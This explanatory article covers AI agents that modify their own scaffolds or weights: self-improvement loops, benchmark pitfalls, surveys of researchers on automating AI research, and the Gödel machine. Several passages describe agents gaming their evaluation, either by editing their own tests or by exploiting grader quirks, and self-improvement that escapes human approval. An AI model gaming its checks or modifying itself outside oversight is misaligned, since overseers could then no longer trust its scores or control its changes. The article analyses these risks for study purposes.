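# AI agents that modify their own architecture: what survey respondents expected and what such systems have done

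## What it means for an AI agent to change its own architecture

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a trained neural network to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands and editing files. Most agents keep the same design until their developers release a new version. A self-modifying agent can change its own design by editing the program that runs it, the notes and instructions it works from, or the numbers inside its neural network, and the change is still in place when the next task begins.

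Researchers tried to build self-modifying programs long before language models existed. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules as pieces of code, which it could rewrite and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), recounts that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules. Systems built before language models also had to search through low-level code or raw network weights for a useful change. Language models made the search much easier, because an agent's instructions and code are now text that the agent can read and write.

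### The parts of an agent

The central part of an agent is its model, the neural network that produces its text and decisions. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. On its own, a model only turns input text into output text, and it retains nothing between calls. The rest of the agent is the scaffold (many papers call it the harness), an ordinary program that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results to it.

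Ren and colleagues write an agent as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, and they split the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent could in principle change any of these. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for each.

| Part | What it does | A lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Give the model standing instructions | Add a rule to run the project's tests before finishing |
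| Memory | Keeps notes from past tasks and retrieves them | Save a note that one project's tests need a database |
| Tools | Let the model act, for instance by searching or editing files | Write a tool that searches a whole code base at once |
| Control logic | Decides when to call the model, retry or stop | Make three attempts and submit the best one |
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Train the model further on its own successful solutions |

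In machine learning, "architecture" often means the layout of a neural network's layers. The term is broader for an agent, where it means the way the developers, or the agent itself, have put the model and the scaffold together.

An agent's scaffold can greatly affect its performance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. The model solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. People wrote both scaffolds, but the gap suggests how much an agent might gain by editing its scaffold without changing its model's weights. Scaffold edits are also quick, easy to undo and open to inspection. Changing the weights takes more computing power, affects everything the model does, and can erase some of what it learned earlier.

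### Self-modification, self-improvement and recursion

Much of an agent's apparent learning does not change the agent. When an agent runs a command, gets an error message and tries something else, it is learning within one task. That learning is lost when the task ends and the scaffold clears the model's working context. Ren and colleagues therefore do not count SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, as self-improving. It can revise a fix several times, but it starts the next job with the same weights and scaffold.

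Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own scaffold or weights and that lasts beyond the current task. Even an agent that adds one line to a notes file and reads that file the next week has modified itself. The change doesn't have to improve the agent. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite "skills" without any task or feedback to guide them. Skills are documents in which experts explain how to do some kind of work. Agents did worse with the rewritten documents on every benchmark, and on one benchmark their scores fell by an average of 15 points after thirty rounds. The rewriting made the documents more like what the model would have written anyway, and the documents first lost the knowledge that the model lacked.

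Self-improvement is self-modification that raises a measured score. Recursive self-improvement also requires the change to make the system better at producing the next improvement. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for agents that keep revising their own designs based on experience. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) holds that repeated optimisation is not enough to establish it. The stricter definition seems more useful because an experiment could show that a system doesn't meet it. Even a system that meets it might not produce the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good imagined in the 1960s, because the remaining improvements could become harder to find even as each version gets better at finding them.

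A five-level scale in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) puts the emphasis on what the agent can do without people:

1. People make every change.
2. The agent suggests changes, but people check and apply them.
3. The agent proposes, applies and checks changes itself, using an improvement procedure that it cannot alter.
4. The agent can also rewrite the improvement procedure, within a limited domain.
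5. The agent can do this across a broad and changing range of domains.

Only the top two levels of the scale count as recursive, and level 2 is a precursor to self-improvement. The scale classifies systems mainly by what they can edit, and a system that is allowed to rewrite its improvement procedure will not necessarily make that procedure work better.

An agent that changes its own architecture differs from one that helps people design a later model. Engineers may use an agent to write training code or run experiments for their company's next model. That work doesn't change the agent, and the next model is a separate system. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction based on who controls the updates, with human engineers picking the data and scheduling the training in a traditional pipeline. AI assistance with later models could speed up AI development a great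 deal without any agent modifying itself.

### The self-modification loop

Systems that edit their own scaffold mostly follow the same loop. *RSIHub* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared software framework for running such systems, in which one round goes roughly as follows.

RSIHub picks an existing version of the agent to build on. That version attempts a set of practice tasks while RSIHub logs what happens. An optional analysis step summarizes the patterns of failure in the logs. An editing agent then proposes a change and makes it, sometimes after trying the idea on a few practice tasks. RSIHub compares the edited files with a list of what the agent may edit, and rejects the proposal if it changes anything else. A clean copy of the new version then attempts a set of test tasks. Finally, a rule based on the score determines whether the new version can serve as a starting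 point for later rounds.

The loop for changing weights is much the same, except that the system uses training instead of file editing. The agent produces training material, a filter may remove the poor examples, and a training run adjusts the weights. If the new weights perform worse, the system can go back to the old ones.

Loops of this kind can still differ in what the agent may edit, what stays fixed, and who scores the result, and these differences affect what a result means. In RSIHub, the researcher lists the editable files in advance. The tests and the division of tasks into sets stay fixed, and the framework does the scoring, which the agent can't change. An agent that could edit its own tests might raise its score by making them easier, and nobody could then tell whether a higher score meant a better agent. EURISKO could rewrite its own rules, but a person did much of the scoring.

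Ren and colleagues sort the field by which part of the agent an update changes and what signal drives the update. They describe three sources of signal for updating weights. The agent can write its own training examples, such as problems with worked solutions. It can judge its own attempts by scoring them, critiquing them or choosing between two answers. Or it can act in an environment and learn from the results, such as whether its code runs. Signals that come only from the model are risky because a model that is confidently wrong may give the same wrong answer every time, and that consistency then looks like evidence that the answer is right.

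The survey groups systems that modify their scaffolds by the component they change: prompts, memory, tools, or the whole scaffold. The signals that guide these changes include test results, the agent's own criticism of its work, and the cost of running it. Editing the whole scaffold comes closest to recursive self-improvement, because the agent can then edit the code that proposes and makes the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, belongs in this group.

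Systems also differ in how much of the work the agent does. An agent that rewrites its prompt makes the change through its own actions. In many systems that update weights, the agent supplies only the data or the feedback, and a separate training program makes the change. The survey counts both as self-improvement but describes only the first as direct self-modification. In the second case, whoever wrote the training program controls more of the process.

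### SWE-bench Verified and held-out tasks

Coding is convenient for this research because a computer can check the results. The best-known benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) has been SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The agent gets the project's code and a problem report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, so a score of 50% means it solved 250 problems.

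Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that SWE-bench Verified concentrates on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details word for word, a sign that it had seen them in training. Memorised answers matter somewhat less when comparing two scaffolds around the same frozen model, because the model has memorised the same answers in both cases. But a new scaffold could still score higher by drawing out more of them.

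A self-modification loop keeps any change that raises the score on the tasks it uses, including changes that help only on those tasks. Researchers therefore hold out some tasks from the improvement process. Wang and colleagues provide for three sets in RSIHub: training tasks that supply the logs, gate tasks for choosing which versions to keep, and sealed tasks for the final report. The largest overall gain in their experiments was 13.5 percentage points, and gains did not always carry over to held-out tasks.

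In *Beneath the Surface*, many of the same researchers studied 16 evolved agents that all used a frozen GPT-5.4 as their model. The average success rate on held-out tasks rose for 10 of the 16. All 16 had gained some tasks that the starting version never solved in eight tries, and all had lost others that it could solve. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten tasks in this way, a loss that the average alone would have hidden.

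Held-out tasks do not expose every misleading gain, either. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the largest gains that earlier work had reported on twelve benchmarks. Adding one well-chosen sentence to the original agent's instructions typically recovered about 90% of the gain. Often the sentence exploited a quirk of the grading, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When the researchers repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A gain that depends on a faulty grader will also appear on held-out tasks if the same grader marks them.

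### A worked example

Suppose that a coding agent has a frozen model and a single tool for changing files, which overwrites the whole file. To fix one line in a file of 2,000 lines, the model has to write out all 2,000 again, and it sometimes drops or garbles a few. The agent attempts 100 test tasks and solves 20. It reads its logs, finds that many failures follow this pattern, and replaces the tool with one that edits single lines. On a second attempt at the 100 tasks it solves 24. (The case is invented.)

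This is self-modification because the tool is part of the scaffold and will still be there for the next task. If the agent had only noticed the trouble halfway through a task and copied more carefully from then on, that would have been learning within the task. The change also counts as self-improvement, at least provisionally, because the score went up. It would be at level 3 of the five-level scale, or level 2 if a person had to check and install the new tool.

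The unchanged agent could easily have scored 24 on a second run, though. If each task were an independent draw with a one-in-five chance of success, the score would have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. Zeng and colleagues found noise of up to 4.5 points on real benchmarks, while the median lead that nine papers reported for their own method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. With noise of 4 points, their formula implies that each version would need about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points.

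Testing many edits makes the problem worse. If the agent had tested 20 edits that had no effect and kept the highest scorer, that version would on average score more than 7 points above its true level by luck. Testing the chosen version on held-out tasks would remove this bias.

Repeated runs and held-out tasks could show that the gain is real, but not that it is recursive. A further rise from 24 to 27 would not show recursion either, because the original agent might have found the same improvement with more attempts. The experimenter needs to compare how well the two versions improve agents. For example, the experimenter could give the old and new versions the same budget and the same third agent to work on, then measure on held-out tasks whose edits helped that agent more. If the new version's edits consistently helped more, the change would have made the agent better at improving agents.

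There is some reason to expect an agent that gets better at its test tasks to get better at modifying itself too. Its scaffold consists of files, so a tool that edits single lines should help with those files as well. But if a separate program with its own fixed tools did all the editing of the scaffold, the agent could get better at its test tasks while the procedure that improves it stayed as good as before.

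## What developers and AI researchers expected

*Will Agents Replace Us?* (Balic, 2025) reports a survey of 130 people, who answered ten multiple-choice questions about AI agents in April and May 2025. Most of them came from an event on coding with AI organised by O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher. The questions included when AI would replace programmers and what kept respondents' organisations from deploying agents. "Self-modification of their own architecture" was one of the answers offered for question 5, and many respondents chose it. The survey came out around the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so respondents had few working examples to go by.

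Balic looked for groups of like-minded people using k-modes, an algorithm that sorts respondents by how many answers they share. The algorithm starts with a few lists of typical answers and assigns each person to the list that best matches their own. It then replaces each list with the most common answers in that group, and repeats both steps until nobody changes groups. This produced three clusters, and self-modification was the most common answer to question 5 in two of them. In one, with 55 people, respondents most often said that their organisations were already deploying agents. In the other, with 57, they more often pointed to regulation, compliance or technical readiness as obstacles. The remaining 14 people mostly had no opinion on question 5 or on most of the other questions.

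Balic reports that 73% of respondents thought humans should have final decision-making authority, and that this preference held across the clusters. Even so, 38% would give up some control in return for large gains in efficiency. It isn't clear what question these developers were answering, so the survey can't support the conclusion that they expected agents to redesign themselves and wanted a person to approve the result.

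### What question 5 asked

Question 5 of the survey, as listed in Balic's appendix, is "What concerns you most about autonomous AI agents?" The four options are that agents won't be capable enough to be useful, that they will be capable but unpredictable or dangerous, that human skills will waste away, and "No opinion". Self-modification appears in a separate table of each cluster's most common answers, but not among these options.

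Most of the questionnaire has the same problem. Leaving aside "No opinion", the table's answers match the appendix's options only for questions 1 and 3. For instance, question 6 in the appendix is about how people and agents should work together, but the table's most common answer is a "fluid/dynamic number based on task", which sounds like a reply to a question about how many agents to use. Question 7 in the appendix is about whether respondents would sacrifice control for efficiency, but the table's answers include job security, as if respondents had been asked what they would be willing to give up. The appendix probably prints a different version of the questionnaire from the one behind the table. That casts some doubt on the 73% and the 38%, since Balic reports both in the appendix's terms.

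The text and the table give different main concerns for the first cluster, too. In the text it is causal reasoning, the ability to work out what causes what, and in the table it is self-modification. Balic also mentions merging answers about "emergent consciousness", another option missing from the appendix. The notes to the survey's code, *AI Agent Survey Analysis* by nibzard, describe the merging as "brittle" because it depends on matching the exact wording of the answers.

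Balic treats the answers as concerns, but the paper doesn't give the wording of the original question. Causal reasoning, self-modification and emergent consciousness all sound like abilities that an agent might acquire, so the question may have asked which ability people expected next, or which one worried them most. A developer who chose self-modification could have been looking forward to it or dreading it.

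It is also uncertain how many people chose self-modification. Balic shows the overall distribution of answers in a chart, but neither the text nor the tables give self-modification's share of all 130 respondents. If question 5 had four options, as in the appendix, 15 people could be enough to make an answer the most common in the cluster of 55, with the others split 14, 13 and 13. Fifteen could also be enough in the cluster of 57. So as few as 30 of the 130 respondents (23%) may have chosen self-modification, or more than 100 if nearly everyone in both clusters chose it.

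The three clusters contain 126 people, which leaves four respondents unaccounted for. Balic calls the cluster findings suggestive rather than definitive, partly because the two main dimensions of the analysis captured only about 19% of the variation in answers. Some of the agreement within each cluster is also a product of the method, because k-modes groups people who gave similar answers.

The respondents also don't represent developers in general. Balic collected little information about who they were, and thinks the sample probably has too many people interested in AI. Some respondents complained that questions were leading or that the options didn't fit their views. The result still suggests that some people interested in coding with AI took self-modification seriously in early 2025, or at least recognised the idea when they saw it in a list.

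### Interviews with AI researchers

Interviews can avoid some of these problems, because the interviewer can explain a term and ask what an answer meant. But the interview studies with AI researchers have mostly been about a related subject, whether AI will take over the work of AI research and development (R&D).

The early studies were small. David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about the tasks that make up AI R&D and when AI might be able to do them. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, asked five researchers to imagine that AI had automated all AI R&D, and to say what would still hold progress back and where extra AI labour would help most.

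For a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". This includes coding agents that help engineers build a new model but never modify themselves.

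Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers arrive sooner. As one put it, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, the researchers worried that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could understand or control it. In six, they said that whoever automated AI research first might gain a lasting lead, and in six they mentioned the loss of jobs or of human relevance.

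The figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They found some candidates by searching for papers using terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops on related subjects. Ten came through professional connections or the recommendations of earlier interviewees. People who have written about a risk, or who agree to spend an hour discussing it, may well take it more seriously than their colleagues. The interviewers deliberately included people who disagreed. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages.

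The coding of the interviews adds some uncertainty to the counts. Field identified the themes without a second person to check them, and the team used the AI model Claude to help sort interviewees into the categories shown in the paper's charts.

Most interviewees had similar expectations for the next few years. Seventeen described AI getting better at programming and then gradually taking on more of the research. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages. First, AI tools speed up researchers who still direct and check the work. Next, AI handles parts of a research project while people set the overall direction. Finally, AI does research alone, from the idea to the result. One professor expected companies to push people out at that point because "the human will become the bottleneck".

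### Where the researchers disagreed

Interviewees disagreed mainly over whether existing methods could get AI to the last stage. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counts 21 interviewees who clearly addressed this, 12 of whom expected current scaling trends to be enough. Scaling means training with more computing power and data. The others saw large obstacles, and some thought AI would first need a breakthrough in an area such as memory, creativity or research taste.

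Fifteen interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Even experienced researchers struggle to spot the important ideas in advance, so it is hard to train a model to do it because nobody can supply the right answers. Two interviewees thought the difficulty was validation, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

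A professor described much of the work as an enormous search through possible settings for building and training a model. With enough computing power, the professor said, AI could carry out that search and use the results to improve its own performance. The professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

These positions partly reflect different ideas of what research is. The objection about ideas is strongest when a result's value takes years to become clear. The search argument is strongest when a computer can score each attempt, which is usually possible for an agent that edits its own scaffold because each new version can be run on a benchmark. Researchers who doubt that AI will invent a new way to train models could therefore still expect an agent to find better tools or instructions for itself.

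Some of the constraints interviewees named apply more directly to self-modification. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and data in five. A researcher at a frontier company also thought that a model has to reach a certain level before it can improve itself usefully, and gave the ability to evaluate and rank its own answers as a simple test. The researcher said that models had only recently become able to do this, and that once a system could judge its own work well enough, people would no longer have to check every step. This would save human time, which the researcher saw as one of the main limits on progress.

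Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, usually because of technical constraints. At least 11 must have both voiced such doubts and ranked automated AI research among the most serious risks. These views are compatible, because AI could make research dangerously fast without each improvement making the next one come sooner. One company researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly work one day, and expected a much more gradual change.

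Researchers at companies and universities differed fairly consistently. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research and said their colleagues and leaders often discussed it. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, and some had thought little about it. A PhD student said anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China said people there also tended to think it was far off, and that Chinese companies were more interested in applications.

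Interviewees gave several explanations for the division. Company researchers had watched their own models beat expectations, and believers were more likely to join these companies. Companies also have investors to impress, while academic reviewers reward criticism. Any of these explanations could be true, and the interviews are not enough to determine which are. Seeing unreleased models helps researchers judge how quickly AI is improving, but it helps less in judging whether the improvement will continue. A person's employer could influence that second judgement, in industry or academia.

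Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed whether the public would get access to models that could speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them for their own use. Four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or that companies would sell weaker versions. The paper's abstract says that 17 of 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, which this breakdown doesn't explain. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Interviewees also said that companies have limited computing power and might gain more by using it for their own research. The main reason for expecting a public release was that AI companies need revenue. If the ten are right, published experiments on self-modifying agents could lag behind what companies run internally.

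Field and colleagues also asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. In some interviews they brought up a proposal from an international meeting of AI scientists in Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Interviewees were divided on red lines. Vague limits are harder to enforce because people can disagree about what counts as crossing them, but a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger.

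A ban on AI systems improving themselves would be hard to write, because its drafters would have to decide whether an agent needs someone's approval to save a useful note to its memory. Several interviewees preferred transparency rules to fixed limits, such as a requirement that companies report how much of their AI research they had automated.

### Milestones and what has happened since

The interviewers asked what would show that AI was about to speed up its own development. The answers varied a good deal:

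- **Coding:** A model writes 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct. A professor noted that such a model could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build and train neural networks.
- **Long tasks:** An agent completes software work that would take a person 40 hours. Several interviewees cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities.
- **Demonstrations:** An AI system trains a model with 7 billion weights almost entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably. Other examples were top results in mathematics competitions and the discovery of new algorithms.
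- **New methods:** An AI system proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works on a large model.
- **Judgement:** Models get better at evaluating research ideas, including in areas that their training didn't cover.
- **Productivity:** AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive.
- **Loss of understanding:** People can no longer tell how a model works, or it stops reasoning in a form that they can read.
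- **Secrecy:** Companies keep very advanced systems for internal use only.

The task-length milestone is the easiest to put a date on. One company researcher assumed that the length of task an agent could complete would double every four months, and guessed that 40 hours was about five doublings away. That would put the milestone about 20 months after the interviews, in the spring of 2027. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the measurement still works for such long tasks. Field notes that measurement is getting harder, because it is difficult to assemble a set of tasks that take people several days.

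In August 2026, Field wrote that AI had passed some of the milestones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced models that matched the best human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Others had built systems that do research autonomously. The AI company Sakana had released an "AI Scientist" that ran experiments and wrote papers, some of which passed peer review for academic workshops. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had built a setup in which an agent repeatedly changes a model's training program, runs the training, and decides whether to keep the change.

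One interviewee had already cited the recent competition results as evidence of what models could do, so the olympiad result is weaker evidence of progress since the interviews than it looks. The research systems are more relevant to self-modification. Karpathy's setup follows much the same loop as a self-modifying agent, except that its agent improves a separate model rather than itself.

Both milestones that Field counts as passed were demonstrations, which show that AI can do something at least once. The productivity milestone would require a large effect on everyday research, which is harder to measure. Field mentions a report by Anthropic that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code with AI tools as they would without them, but Anthropic added that this probably didn't make them eight times as productive.

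People inside the companies have become more outspoken since the interviews. Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement that their employers might soon be able to automate AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so concern about automated research extends to the companies' leaders. The statement asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Because the signatories were self-selected, their number is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

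### The 2023 survey on an intelligence explosion

The interviews don't show what AI researchers as a whole think, but a much larger, older survey from October 2023 covered a related question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those they contacted responded. The team kept its invitations vague about the topic to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and generally offered participants $50. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI might arrive, so this group was quite different from the one Field and colleagues interviewed.

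The survey included three questions about an intelligence explosion, and each participant received one of them. The first presented an argument that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would "accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". Over less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times as fast). Participants were then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

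Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% gave it an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)". Respondents were judging what would happen if AI did nearly all R&D, not predicting that it would.

The other two questions asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". As worded in the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022), the research group behind the surveys, one question asked how likely it was that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase" as a result, for example by a factor of ten. In 2023, the median answer was 20% for within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% for within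 30 years. The last question asked how likely it was that there would be AI vastly better than humans in all professions. The median answers were 10% after two years and 60% after 30.

These answers are more consistent than they may seem, because someone could think a tenfold speed-up is unlikely in the first two years and still expect one eventually. Grace and colleagues conclude that, overall, the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial chance. The medians had barely changed since 2016, although forecasts for many AI abilities became earlier between 2022 and 2023.

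The survey also showed how much the wording of a question can matter. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers were so far apart when the two events are almost the same. The questions came with different instructions and in different contexts, which may explain part of the gap. Since two such similar questions produced dates 69 years apart, little can be concluded from Balic's question 5, whose wording is unknown.

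The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest, because respondents gave them before coding agents became common and some of the forecasts already look outdated. Respondents thought it would take more than ten years to reach a 50% chance that AI could carry out a machine learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. Less than three years later, Field cited a system whose papers had passed review at workshops. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conferences, but the remaining gap looks much smaller than respondents expected.

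The main report on the survey was not published in a journal until October 2025. As of January 2026, the newest survey posts on the AI Impacts blog explained the survey's methods and reanalyzed the 2023 data, and none gave results from a later round. Other forecasters had meanwhile turned to automated AI research. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, how much AI progress might accelerate and how that would affect society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a separate round of questions, put to a standing panel, about AI's effect on AI R&D.

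### Different questions for different people

These studies were about different things, so their results can't be combined to show that developers and researchers expect AI to improve itself.

| Study | Who took part | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| Balic | 130 people, mostly from an event on coding with AI, in spring 2025 | AI agents in general, with changes to their own architecture as one answer to an unknown question |
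| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers, many with relevant publications, in August and September 2025 | Whether AI will automate AI research, and with what risks |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors of AI papers, in October 2023 | The future of AI, including whether it would make technology advance much faster |

Agents could improve themselves, AI could speed up AI research, and AI could speed up technology in general, and any of these could happen without the others. A company could automate most of its research by running thousands of copies of an agent that never changes. An agent could rewrite its own tools every day and get better at fixing bugs while contributing nothing to AI research. Technology could advance much faster because AI had become cheap enough to use in every laboratory, even if people still designed each new model. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may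 think that all three will happen, each leading to the next, but a survey about one step isn't evidence for the next.

Of the 39 forecasting tasks in the 2023 survey, the closest to self-modification was to "download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans". Fine-tuning a large language model (LLM) means training it further on chosen data, and the task required this training to improve the model's score on a benchmark picked in advance. Respondents gave at least an even chance that this would be feasible for AI by 2028. The task involved a separate model, but an agent running on an open-weights model could in principle fine-tune a copy of its own weights and switch to the improved version.

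## Two theoretical models of a self-modifying agent

An agent that can switch to a new version of itself needs a way to tell whether the new version is better. Tests give only partial evidence, because a change can raise scores now and cause problems much later. Two theoretical models use mathematics instead. The first is the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The second is used to study whether an agent that can rewrite its own goals would do so. Both models leave out most of the detail of real systems, which makes it possible to prove things about the models.

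### How the Gödel machine works

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm that controls a robot. It also has a utility function, a formula that gives a number to how well things are likely to go. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

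u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, including its code, and Env is the state of its environment. The reward at each time step is r, and T is the last step. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

The machine reasons from axioms, which are statements it takes as true without proof. They describe how its hardware moves from one state to the next, its initial code, the resources each action uses, and what the designer knows about the environment. They also include the utility function. The code can contain a full description of itself without infinite regress, because a program can be written to print its own text.

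The last part is a proof searcher, which looks for new code and a proof that switching to it would be useful. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what is in the machine's memory, so they can't add an invalid step.

The searcher divides its time among programs according to the probability each one has at the start. In phase i, it runs every program whose probability p is at least 1/2^i, for up to 2^i × p steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. The search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the right program would need by itself, although the constant can be enormous. Since the searcher is part of the machine's code, the machine can replace it with a faster one if it can prove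 that the replacement would help.

### The condition for a rewrite

The machine switches to new code once it has proved this statement for a particular moment t:

u(switch at t) > u(carry on with the current code at t)

The machine doesn't have to work out either number, only which is larger. Schmidhuber gives the example of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. If the change takes very little time to install, proving that it is worth making may be easy, even when nobody could calculate the machine's lifetime reward.

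The condition is stricter than it looks, because carrying on with the current code includes carrying on with the search. Suppose that a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. It finds new code that would earn 2 points an hour but has no proof searcher. Installing any new code takes an hour, during which the machine earns nothing, so switching would bring in 999 × 2 = 1,998 points. Suppose the machine can also prove that ten more hours of searching would turn up code that earns 3 points an hour. Waiting would then bring in 10 + 989 × 3 = 2,977 points, and the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better. If the first rewrite had kept the searcher, the machine could install it now and the better code later, for 20 + 988 × 3 = 2,984 points. In that case it should switch at once. (The numbers are invented.)

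Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Any rewrite that the machine has proved useful then has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one, because if waiting were better, the machine could not have proved the opposite. The same proof covers later rewrites, including rewrites of the code that does the rewriting, because their effects on future reward are already part of the comparison.

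The theorem shows that switching to the new code is better than continuing with the machine's current searcher. "Globally optimal" suggests more than this, since the theorem doesn't show that the new code is the best possible. A machine with a poor searcher has little to gain by continuing to search, so it could accept a small improvement and still satisfy the theorem.

### Useful changes without proofs, and proofs from wrong axioms

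A Gödel machine does not make a useful change unless it can prove the change useful. Some useful changes have no such proof, since any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs too long to find in the machine's lifetime. One can even construct an environment in which the machine could never prove that any rewrite was worth making.

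Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry anyone, because people can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong about engineers, who improve programs all the time by trying a change, measuring the result and accepting some risk of a mistake. The *Darwin Godel Machine* also replaces proof with testing.

Wrong axioms are a more serious problem because they can cause harmful changes. If the axioms contradict each other, the machine can prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful. Axioms can also be consistent but false. If they give a robot's battery life as ten hours when it is really six, the robot could correctly prove from them that it should adopt an eight-hour route, and then stop partway. Consistency is enough for Schmidhuber's argument about what the machine can prove, but whether a rewrite helps in the real world depends on whether the axioms are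 true.

Schmidhuber suggests using probabilities to describe unreliable hardware and uncertain environments. The machine would then prove that a change is likely to help, which is more realistic than proving that it will. But these probabilities come from the axioms, so they can be wrong too.

Every proof a Gödel machine finds is about the utility function its designer wrote down. Schmidhuber points out that some environments give the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. A Gödel machine in such an environment might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

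### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A self-modifying agent that relies on proof must also decide whether to trust the proofs its next version will find. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this is hard. "Tiling" refers to a series of agents that each build another of the same kind, like identical tiles covering a floor.

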